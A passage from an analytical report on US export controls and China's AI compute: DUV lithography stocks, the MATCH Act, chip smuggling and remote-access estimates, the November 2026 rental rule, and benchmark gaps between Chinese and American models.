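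A rough calculation suggests that SMIC's advanced processors need only a small part of this stock. Suppose one immersion machine makes 4,000 exposures a day and a 7 nm wafer needs 60 of them. The machine can then handle 2,000 wafers a month, so the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC in 2026 would take about 30 machines. Real figures vary from fab to fab, but even if SMIC needs three times as many machines, advanced processors would take only about a quarter of the 340. The other machines print memory and ordinary chips.

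A ban on new sales alone would therefore do little to limit Huawei's supply of processor dies in the next few years. It would matter more for memory, which is already the scarcer component. If each wafer takes 20 immersion exposures, making the two million memory wafers a month in Epoch's optimistic case for 2030 would take about 330 machines, nearly as many as China now has for all chips combined.

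New machines might not let SMIC make much finer chips. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have. The Dutch government has restricted exports of the best immersion machines since 2023, so any that ASML can still sell to China are less precise than the best ones SMIC already owns.

### Chinese toolmakers

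Chinese-made tools are replacing foreign ones in many of the other steps of chipmaking. Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Foreign suppliers' sales to China also grew for much of that time, so local suppliers' sales must have grown even faster.

But they are further behind in lithography than the average suggests. SMEE, ASML's counterpart in Shanghai, sells mainly i-line machines, which use 365 nm light, and some DUV machines. CSIS puts its share of the world market for i-line machines, its strongest type, at only 4 percent. SMEE also has an immersion machine, the SSA/800-10W, which could replace many of ASML's if it worked well in a factory, but Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* says nobody has confirmed its use in production.

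Another company, SiCarrier, has links to Huawei, is reportedly developing machines for 28 nm chips, and has been hiring aggressively from foreign competitors. A good domestic immersion machine would probably help China more this decade than an EUV prototype, because SMIC could use it immediately in processes it already knows. It would also be easier to build. It still needs excellent lenses and very accurate stages, but it doesn't need the tin plasma and vacuum that EUV requires, and Chinese engineers have hundreds of working immersion machines to study.

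### What the MATCH Act would do

American export controls still allow China some access to these older machines because the United States doesn't make them. ASML makes most of them, and its main competitor is Nikon of Japan. If only the Dutch government stopped sales, some Chinese customers could buy from Nikon instead. Tokyo Electron likewise competes with American companies in several other kinds of tool. An investigation by John Moolenaar's House committee on China found that five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers had raised their sales to Chinese state-owned companies from $9.5 billion in 2022 to $26.2 billion in 2024.

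The MATCH Act is meant to get the allies to adopt the American rules. Members of Congress introduced it in both chambers in April 2026. The texts differ, as a comparison of the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) with the US House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) shows:

| Clause | Senate bill | House version |
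|---|---|---|
| Tools to keep out of China altogether | All immersion DUV machines; cryogenic etchers; cobalt deposition tools; tools for making vertical connections through chips; tools that already need a licence | Immersion DUV machines; tools whose export licences officials already presume they will refuse |
| Facilities to cut off | Chinese-owned fabs that make advanced chips; all facilities of SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei and Hua Hong; Chinese toolmakers; affiliates and partners of these firms | Fabs in China that make advanced chips; facilities of SMIC, CXMT and YMTC; Chinese toolmakers |
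| Servicing at those facilities | Needs a licence, which officials must refuse | Needs a licence, which officials may grant |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days, plus up to 90 | 240 days, plus up to 60 |
| Expiry | None | After five years |

(YMTC is China's main maker of storage chips, and Hua Hong makes mostly older kinds of chip.)

The countrywide ban on tools is meant to stop Chinese companies from buying a machine for a fab that makes ordinary chips and later moving it to one that makes advanced chips, as they can under the present rules. Supporters quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) want to prevent such moves, which is hard to do without banning the machine from the whole country. Both versions exempt existing foreign-owned fabs in China, such as those of South Korean companies.

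The ban would cover any tool that China doesn't yet make well and in quantity. Under the Senate bill, a tool would meet both conditions only if Chinese suppliers could fill 75 percent of the demand from China and the other countries the bill targets, and if chipmakers elsewhere were just as willing to buy the Chinese tool as the market leader's. By that test, immersion machines would stay banned for years.

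The Senate's wider list matters for memory because HBM makers need tools that etch and fill the vertical connections through each memory die, and CXMT already struggles with those connections. The clause on toolmakers could matter even more in the long run, since it would cut Chinese companies off from the foreign parts they use in their own machines. The House version mentions light sources, optics, lasers and the devices that hold wafers in place as parts officials should consider.

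If an allied government misses the deadline, the United States would apply its own rules to that country's companies. Both bills would give it authority over any foreign machine that contains any American parts, or any chips designed or made with American technology, which covers practically every modern machine. The House bill would apply the rules almost automatically. Under the Senate bill, officials would first have to certify that diplomacy had failed and that more delay would materially harm American security.

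Congress is close to adding the bill to the annual defence law. A House committee approved an amended version by 36 votes to 8 on 22 April, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. The Senate later added the bill's text to its own defence bill. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to keep the measure in the final defence bill that both chambers will vote on. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

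Negotiators had not yet published the final text, so it was unclear which deadline they had chosen. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland's sources said the negotiators had softened one clause, so that ASML and other toolmakers would need American permission to service the restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so.

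### Why servicing could matter sooner

Machines already in China's fabs continue to work after sales stop, but they begin to wear out when servicing stops. A lithography machine needs new parts for its light source, regular cleaning, software updates and frequent recalibration. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that chipmakers rely on ASML's support to avoid interruptions and improve their existing machines.

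SMIC's most advanced chips would probably be affected first. If the machines drift until each of four exposures is off by 3 nm instead of 2, the combined error grows from about 4 nm to 6 nm, more than a third of the width of SMIC's finest lines. Some chips that would have worked before would fail. The same drift would have little effect on a fab printing 28 nm chips.

Bernstein's analysts thought in April that the original bill would make it nearly impossible to maintain existing equipment and could freeze China's advanced chipmaking at its current level, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Νομοθεσία MATCH μπλοκάρει τις φιλοδοξίες της Κίνας στους ημιαγωγούς*. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the United States already forbids Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to service tools in China's advanced fabs. SMIC has introduced N+3 despite this ban, which is some evidence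 against Bernstein's forecast.

Lithography machines are probably harder to maintain without their maker than etching or deposition tools, and SMIC has fewer Chinese alternatives for them. But Chinese companies would have time to stockpile parts before the deadline, and under both versions of the bill, officials must take steps against stockpiling if they give an ally more time. Fabs could also strip some machines to repair others. If advanced processors need only a few dozen of the 340 machines, China could keep those running for years by making fewer ordinary chips. Losing ASML's engineers would lower yields quite soon, but it probably wouldn't stop AI chip production.

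The effect of the softened clause also depends on American officials, who could refuse every request to service SMIC's machines or approve nearly all of them in exchange for something else. The rules might be stricter for parts than for visits by engineers, because both April texts would stop the export of anything with American content to the listed fabs. If the final law keeps that ban, an ASML engineer could be allowed to repair a machine but not to bring the part needed to do it.

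### The Dutch refusal

The Dutch government opposes the US bill. In November it called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, told reporters during a visit to Beijing that his government was focused on stopping the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that "the US is not the boss of Veldhoven", the town where ASML has its headquarters. *ASML Aktie im Zangengriff der Politik*, an article on a German investor site, reports that the EU's trade ministers have objected too.

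The Netherlands has given way to American pressure before, over EUV machines in 2019 and over DUV machines several times since. In September 2024 it changed its rules to match those of the United States, then took over the American licensing of two older immersion models. It has more to lose this time, because China buys far more DUV machines than it would have bought EUV ones. But ASML can't easily defy the United States, because its machines contain American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in California.

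Opponents of the bill in the United States say a fixed deadline would make a deal harder. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, from the polemical pro-Trump newsletter amuse on X, describes a hypothetical offer by the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, to stop servicing at once the best machines at several advanced Chinese fabs if ASML can keep selling to some older ones. The article argues that President Trump should be free to accept, but the bill might forbid this because it requires allied rules to have the same practical effect as American ones. The deal would be good for Washington if the aim is to slow China's production of AI chips quickly.

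Supporters answer that voluntary diplomacy has been tried and hasn't worked well enough. ChinaTalk reports that many in Washington think the allies have been slow to adopt and enforce American rules, and the United States hasn't substantially updated its own chip controls since December 2024. A deadline makes the threat more believable, at least if the allies expect Washington to enforce it. ChinaTalk also reports that Sjoerdsma plans to ask the administration not to enforce the law if it passes, so his government seems to doubt that enforcement is certain.

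Japan's position gets far less attention, although the law would also apply to Nikon and Tokyo Electron. China accounts for a larger share of Tokyo Electron's revenue than of ASML's. If the Netherlands agreed and Japan did not, Nikon could sell China some of the machines ASML no longer could, until the United States applied its rules to Nikon.

### What the ban would cost, and what China might copy

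ASML uses some of its profits from China to pay for research, so a ban might slow the company that keeps the West ahead. Bernstein estimates that a complete ban on immersion machines would put 16 percent of ASML's revenue at risk, while JPMorgan expects an effect of about 10 percent. That is €4 billion to €7 billion of this year's sales of about €44.5 billion.

But ASML has more orders than it can fill. *ASML Aktie*, another article on the investor site, reports that ASML's revenue grew 55 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Its managers expect demand to exceed planned capacity in 2027 and 2028, so other customers might buy some of the machines that China couldn't. The loss of research money is therefore a weak objection as long as the AI boom lasts. It would be stronger in a slump, and is already stronger for toolmakers that rely more on China.

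A different worry is that Chinese companies would take the machines apart and copy them. Lithos Graphein, a lithography veteran who writes under a pseudonym, told Hindustan Times that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, the machines would probably end up with Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to make its own. Aishengna could hire ASML's local engineers, dismantle the machines and study the data stored in them.

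This would help China, though the Shenzhen team already takes DUV machines apart and employs former ASML staff. ASML's contracts and its engineers' regular visits don't seem to have prevented that. The ban would also leave many trained Chinese service engineers looking for work and give fabs a strong reason to share what they know. They might learn to maintain the machines within a few years. Building new ones would take longer, since service engineers can replace a lens or a laser without knowing how to make one.

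The ban would also certainly increase sales of Chinese tools, as the backfire argument predicts. In October the American trade association for chip equipment makers and two other business groups told Senate leaders that rigid rules would encourage Chinese substitutes. But unlike earlier controls, the ban would cut Chinese toolmakers off from many foreign parts, which should slow them for a while. Nobody has a good estimate of which effect would be larger.

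Finally, the same machines also print ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which carmakers and electronics companies use in large numbers. Without new DUV machines, China couldn't expand that production, and prices could rise everywhere. Buyers of older memory chips would also suffer, because they are counting on new Chinese supply to bring down very high prices. The White House has reportedly asked Congress for this reason to limit the bill to equipment for advanced chips.

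An exemption for ordinary chips would bring back the problem of fabs moving machines, because multiple patterning lets a fab use many of the same machines for ordinary and advanced chips. A ban on new sales wouldn't shut any existing fab, so it would slow growth more than it would cause sudden shortages, and companies elsewhere could build new fabs if prices rose. A strict servicing ban at SMIC and Hua Hong would put the world's supply of ordinary chips at greater risk, especially if China kept its best-maintained machines for AI processors.

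## How much foreign computing power reaches China

Chinese companies get about two-thirds of their AI computing power from foreign chips, according to two estimates made in 2026. They bought some of these chips legally and others from smugglers. They also rent chips in data centres abroad. As long as these routes stay open, the weakness of China's own chip production matters less.

### Legal purchases

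Legal imports are the easiest to count because the companies that sell chips to China publish their sales. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) used these figures to estimate that Chinese companies had legally bought about 460,000 H100-equivalents since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 395,000 to 570,000.

The roughly 1.5 million H20s that Nvidia sold China account for nearly half of that total. Another third, about 155,000 H100-equivalents, came from the chips with slower data exchange. A gap in the October 2022 rule let Nvidia sell these in China until the October 2023 rule.

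Washington can stop legal sales by refusing licences, but in January 2026 it issued a rule allowing nearly one million H200s to be sold to China. That was about twice everything China had legally bought before, but Beijing let in few of them. In November Nvidia said it was "no longer shipping" the H200 to China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. Legal imports of Nvidia's better chips had therefore almost stopped by December, though they could quickly resume if both governments changed their policies.

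### Smuggling

Analysts have to infer the scale of smuggling from the cases that come to light. The most detailed attempt, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China, and about as much as the American lab xAI had at the time.

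Epoch estimated the number in two ways. The first starts with chips that disappear from legitimate trade. Epoch collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, and the chips in them add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up almost 90 percent of the total. The US Justice Department accuses employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts had not yet ruled on most of the accusations.

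Epoch then reduced the total, because some accusations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that about a quarter of diverted chips are detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but allowed for a range of 10 to 80 percent. If half of the 282,000 reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the true total is 564,000. At a detection rate of 10 percent it is 1.4 million, and at 80 percent it is 176,000. Epoch's full calculation gives similar results, with a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate.

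The second method starts with the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers, probably between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be about 200 to 12,000. It then added some chips for buyers who don't use dealers. This gives a median of 700,000 and an even wider range. For its final figure, Epoch averaged the two results, with more weight on the first.

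ChinaTalk's median for smuggling is lower, at 452,000, with a range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. The two estimates overlap, but this isn't independent confirmation, because both draw on an earlier CNAS model of smuggling in 2024. About half of the difference between them arises because Epoch thinks smugglers brought in more of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which do about two and a half times as much arithmetic as an H100.

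One new case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro indictment. The Wall Street Journal has since made a much larger accusation, that Megaspeed helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025, according to Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China*. Epoch had counted only $1.7 billion for Megaspeed. At the same price per unit of computing power, $12 billion would buy nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than Epoch's median for all smugglers together.

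That is hard to reconcile with earlier reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. Either that reporting missed most of the imports or the new figure is too high. But even half the new figure would suggest that Epoch's median is too low.

### Tracking chips after delivery

Smuggling is hard to stop because the chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a September study for the research group C4ADS, found that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. Servers with Blackwell chips were reportedly found in Shanghai, and on 30 November the Taiwanese company Gigabyte said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

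Nvidia announced on the same day that it would require some foreign customers to prove where their chips are. The requirement covers neoclouds, cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They will have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, which collects data from each server, such as its power use, temperature and network delay. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the chip signs this data with a digital certificate that Nvidia builds into it at the factory, so another device can't easily impersonate it.

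The time a chip takes to answer a server puts an upper limit on the distance between them. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within two milliseconds, one for each direction, can't be more than 200 kilometres away. Several servers together can narrow down the location. Such checks are precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts their accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

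But a smuggler can leave the software off. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites a TechCrunch report that Fleet Intelligence can't identify smuggled chips by itself and doesn't send data directly to Nvidia. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says instead that the data go to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The tool is more useful for finding out which chips are missing. A company that imported 136,000 chips and could show the location of only 86,000 would have to explain the other 50,000 at the next audit.

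The software currently covers a little over 100,000 chips, less than 2 percent of the number Nvidia is making in 2026, and Nvidia hasn't said when the new requirement begins. Congress could make location checks compulsory and much more widespread. The Chip Security Act, one of several measures that senators considered adding to the annual defence bill, would require them on advanced AI chips. The American chip industry's association called such requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Nvidia didn't comment, but its announcement on 30 November makes the industry's objection harder to defend.

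Better tracking would mainly help with chips that legitimate owners still hold. The hundreds of thousands already in China will remain useful until they break or become obsolete. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service them, which may make them harder to use in large clusters.

### Renting chips abroad

In April ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents in data centres abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That was more than they got from legal imports and smuggling combined. ChinaTalk listed the foreign data centres that Chinese companies were known to use, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added an allowance for those it had missed. The largest uncertainty was a site in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Cloud companies know the true numbers, but the four largest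 American ones would not tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity served Chinese firms.

Rented chips are especially useful for training. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which are newer than most chips in China and are in larger clusters. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimated that renting supplied about a fifth of China's total computing power but a third of what could train the most advanced models, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

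ChinaTalk had been more sceptical in April, when it wrote that network delays would probably prevent large-scale training on rented chips. This argument was weak because a delay between engineers in Beijing and chips in Johor makes little difference to training, although the chips do have to exchange data quickly with each other. One reader of the article pointed out that China's limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

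The United States can't switch off chips in China, so rented chips are also the only part of China's foreign computing power that it can take away after China has begun using them. For example, it can put pressure on a data centre in Malaysia that needs to keep buying chips from Nvidia.

### Adding up the estimates

The Institute for Progress made its own estimate in October. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, it put China's total at 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including 1 million rented ones, or just over a fifth. The institute attributes about another fifth to smuggling. The table compares the estimates in millions of H100-equivalents:

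| Estimate | Legal imports and Chinese chips | Smuggled | Rented | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 1.4 | 0.45 | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Epoch AI, April 2026 | About 1.2 | 0.66 | Not counted | About 1.9 |
| Institute for Progress, October 2026 | About 2.7 | About 0.9 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | Not given | Not given | 1.2 | About 6 |

(The figures marked "about" follow from shares that the analysts published. The last total assumes that the 1.2 million rented units are the whole of the fifth that ChinaTalk attributes to renting.)

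Epoch's and ChinaTalk's April estimates differ mainly because Epoch left out rented chips. Without them, ChinaTalk's total falls from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100 equivalents, almost the same as Epoch's. A speech on the website of China's National Data Administration reportedly put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations a second). If that refers to 16-bit arithmetic, the usual measure in Chinese statistics, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to both totals without rented chips. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese labs need to train and run their models, also came to 2.8 million including rented chips.

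The later totals are higher mainly because China kept acquiring chips. Based on Epoch's estimate of Huawei's output, Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If smuggling continued at the pace Epoch estimated for 2025, it would add about half a million more. Adding both to ChinaTalk's April total gives 4.4 million, close to the Institute for Progress figure. The difference in dates doesn't fully explain ChinaTalk's total of 6 million. Rounding might explain some of the rest, since the total would be only 5 million if "roughly a fifth" meant 24 percent.

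ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share also depends on its date. It fell from over a third in April to a fifth in November because the total about doubled while the amount rented grew slightly.

All these totals are uncertain. ChinaTalk's 90 percent range for April is 1.8 million to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk seems to have added up the low ends of its four ranges, then the high ends. That makes the total range too wide if the four errors are independent, because the four estimates would rarely all be too high or all be too low. But the smuggling and rental estimates both depend on a guess about how much remains hidden, so they could easily both be too high or both be too low.

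### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, Chinese companies could rent the chips they weren't allowed to buy. An October 2023 rule barred chip exports to third countries if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it didn't say whether that included renting out the chips' computing power. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May 2026 that the Bureau of Industry and Security had the power to attach conditions to chip licences but historically hadn't used it. In August, the bureau was still working out how Chinese companies rented chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

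The bureau issued a rule against remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. A company now needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (National Law Review, 2026). The same limit applies to companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes. The rule also covers foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, and it counts linked data centres together.

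An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Four racks of Nvidia's B300 chips would exceed it, according to another article in the National Law Review (2026). To replace the 1.2 million H100-equivalents they rent, Chinese companies would need about 1,600 unconnected data centres, each just below the limit, and they couldn't easily combine those centres for one training run.

Chip sellers must obtain records of the data centre's checks on the customers who rent the chips, including who ultimately owns those customers. If the data centre refuses, the bureau presumes that the seller knows about any Chinese customers unless the seller can settle the matter first. A data centre that starts renting to Chinese companies after the chips arrive also needs a licence. Those already renting to them have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get one. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule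 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that those without a licence could face restrictions on future exports.

The rule separately requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipments monthly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates need a licence, with some exceptions. The rule also makes it harder for Chinese designers to have advanced chips made by foreign companies such as TSMC and Samsung.

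Chinese companies can still rent chips for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users, if someone files a notice with the bureau. This exemption lets ByteDance and others keep running shopping and social media services abroad. But the same chips could train a language model, so inspectors would have to check what the companies do with them.

Data centres inside the United States are a bigger gap, because chips installed there have never been exported. ChinaTalk expects the bureau to deal with this. Carnegie thinks Chinese companies probably already rent some chips in the United States, but prefer to rent them in other countries, where Washington can't monitor them as easily.

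### Legal authority and enforcement

American export law was written for goods, software and technology that cross borders, and it is less clear whether it covers computing power sold as a service. The new rule mostly avoids this question by controlling the chips according to how the data centre will use them. Its weakest point is probably the requirement for chips already abroad, since a data centre can take on a Chinese customer without moving anything. The bureau also claims that its 2023 rule already prohibited some of this renting, which surprised many companies because it hadn't enforced the rule that way.

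Congress could remove the doubt by giving the rule explicit authority. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, but it had not become law by early December. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia now supports legislation to grant that authority.

The greater doubt is whether the Commerce Department, which includes the bureau, wants to enforce the rule. According to ChinaTalk, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the writing of the rule, while Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had been accused of stalling a crackdown on chip diversion. The bureau will decide licence applications case by case and hasn't published its criteria, so it could approve most of them. ChinaTalk also points to the return of Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November during a scandal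 over his relationship with a former head of Megaspeed. Under pressure from President Trump, Nvidia's board reinstated him about a week after the rule came out. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, the research firm Rhodium Group expects American policy to fall between making deals with China and enforcing the controls strictly.

Even so, the rule should be easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling, because large data centres stay in one place, use a lot of electricity and need regular supplies from a few companies. Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The rule seems to have had an effect before the 90 days were up, since Asian data centres now have spare capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

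The effect would grow with time. The Institute for Progress forecast in October, before the rule, that China's total would reach 8.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, 2.8 million of them rented. If the rule ended renting completely and nothing replaced it, China would have 6 million, almost a third less than forecast but still more than the institute's estimate for 2026.

### What Tencent and Alibaba expect

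Tencent says the rule will slow its next model but won't do much harm to its cloud business. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, told analysts that Tencent's cloud mainly runs finished models, which it can do on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips, according to The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue*. Martin Lau, its president, said Chinese companies would have less advanced computing power for training. Tencent has reason to reassure investors about revenue, so its admission that training will suffer is more credible than its claim about the cloud business.

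Alibaba told investors in November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the consequences.

Both companies are moving some of their spending to Chinese chips. The Straits Times' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* reports that Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan (about $4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget, including rentals, to domestic suppliers. Alibaba had planned to spend more abroad than Tencent.

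This money will help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers, but it can't quickly buy much more computing power while memory is scarce. If Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance all try to buy more Chinese chips in 2027, much of the extra money will go to higher prices, or the three will take chips from smaller companies. They haven't decided how much spending to move because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule.

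## Whether less computing power keeps Chinese models behind

The best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, even though the Institute for Progress estimates that the leading American labs have about sixteen times as much compute as the leading Chinese labs. Compute might matter less than supporters of the controls believe, or Chinese labs may have found ways to make up for the shortage. The tests used to compare models may also understate the gap.

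### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and dates each model by its public release. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. The gap looked smaller in 2026. Epoch AI found that since January the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind the best closed ones. The top open models were Chinese, so this roughly compares China with the United States.

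A lag measured in months is very sensitive to small differences in score. In April the Beijing lab Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, five months older, had scored 153.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5, eight months older, had scored 150. K2.6 therefore counts as about five months behind, but with a score two points lower it would have been eight months behind. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 is much wider than two points, from 148 to 159. According to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the lag is so sensitive because labs release models only every few weeks or months, so visible progress comes in jumps.

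The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found a longer lag. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April on nine sets of tasks in five fields. It treated the models as students and the tasks as exam questions, and estimated every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. V4 came out level with GPT-5, about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results had implied a lag of about two months. Some of the scores, in percent, show where the difference comes from:

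| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Not public | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | Not public | 78 | 60 | 44 |

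V4 is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on these public tests and more than thirty points behind on the other two. CAISI is part of a government with a stake in the result, but it chose its tests in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

The gap in cyberattack skills seemed to be closing until the summer. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July study by Britain's AI Security Institute, tested V4 and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). GLM-5.2 was four months behind the frontier on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a long simulated attack on a company network. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months. It warned that these results cover only cyber skills and that it hadn't tuned the open models to get the best out of them.

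But GLM-5.2 had only matched American models from before April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought a sudden jump in cyber ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, didn't repeat that jump, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The testers gave each model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models turned about 20 of them, on average, into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose, while K3 did this with none. K3 completed the network attack in one attempt out of ten, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3, then the best open model on cyber, six to seven months behind.

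The most recent general comparison looks worse for China but is hard to interpret. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the gap between the best American and open models at nine points on the same index in June. The index changed its method between June and November, so the gap hasn't necessarily doubled.

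All these measurements leave out unreleased models. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their best models internally for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. Chinese labs are therefore probably seven or eight months behind on released models, and nine or ten months behind when unreleased models are counted.

### How a shortage of compute becomes a delay

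Effective compute is the amount of hardware a lab uses multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Labs can improve their models by increasing either. If the leader's hardware grows fivefold a year and its algorithms become three times as efficient each year, its effective compute grows by a factor g of 15 a year. Both rates are round assumptions, though the first is close to the 4.2-fold yearly growth of the largest training runs.

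A follower with 1/R of the leader's effective compute has as much as the leader had at some earlier date. If that was d years ago, the leader's effective compute has since grown by a factor of g^d. So g^d = R, which gives

d = ln R / ln g

With R = 10 and g = 15, the delay is 0.85 years, or about ten months. This assumes that the follower gets every new algorithm as soon as the leader does. If its algorithms are instead as old as its models, it is using the same ones the leader had d years ago, and only the growth in hardware separates the two. Then g is 5 and the delay is about 17 months. The same calculation for other values of R gives these delays in months:

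| Leader's compute advantage (R) | Follower has the newest algorithms (g = 15) | Follower's algorithms are as old as its models (g = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 16 | 12 | 21 |
| 48 | 17 | 29 |

The formula assumes that a model's ability depends only on effective compute, that R and g stay constant, and that both sides put the same share of their compute into their best model. None of these assumptions is exactly true. But the Institute for Progress estimates that a sixteenfold advantage should give a lead of 13 months, which implies a g of about 13 and is close to the result in the table. The public gap is shorter, at seven or eight months.

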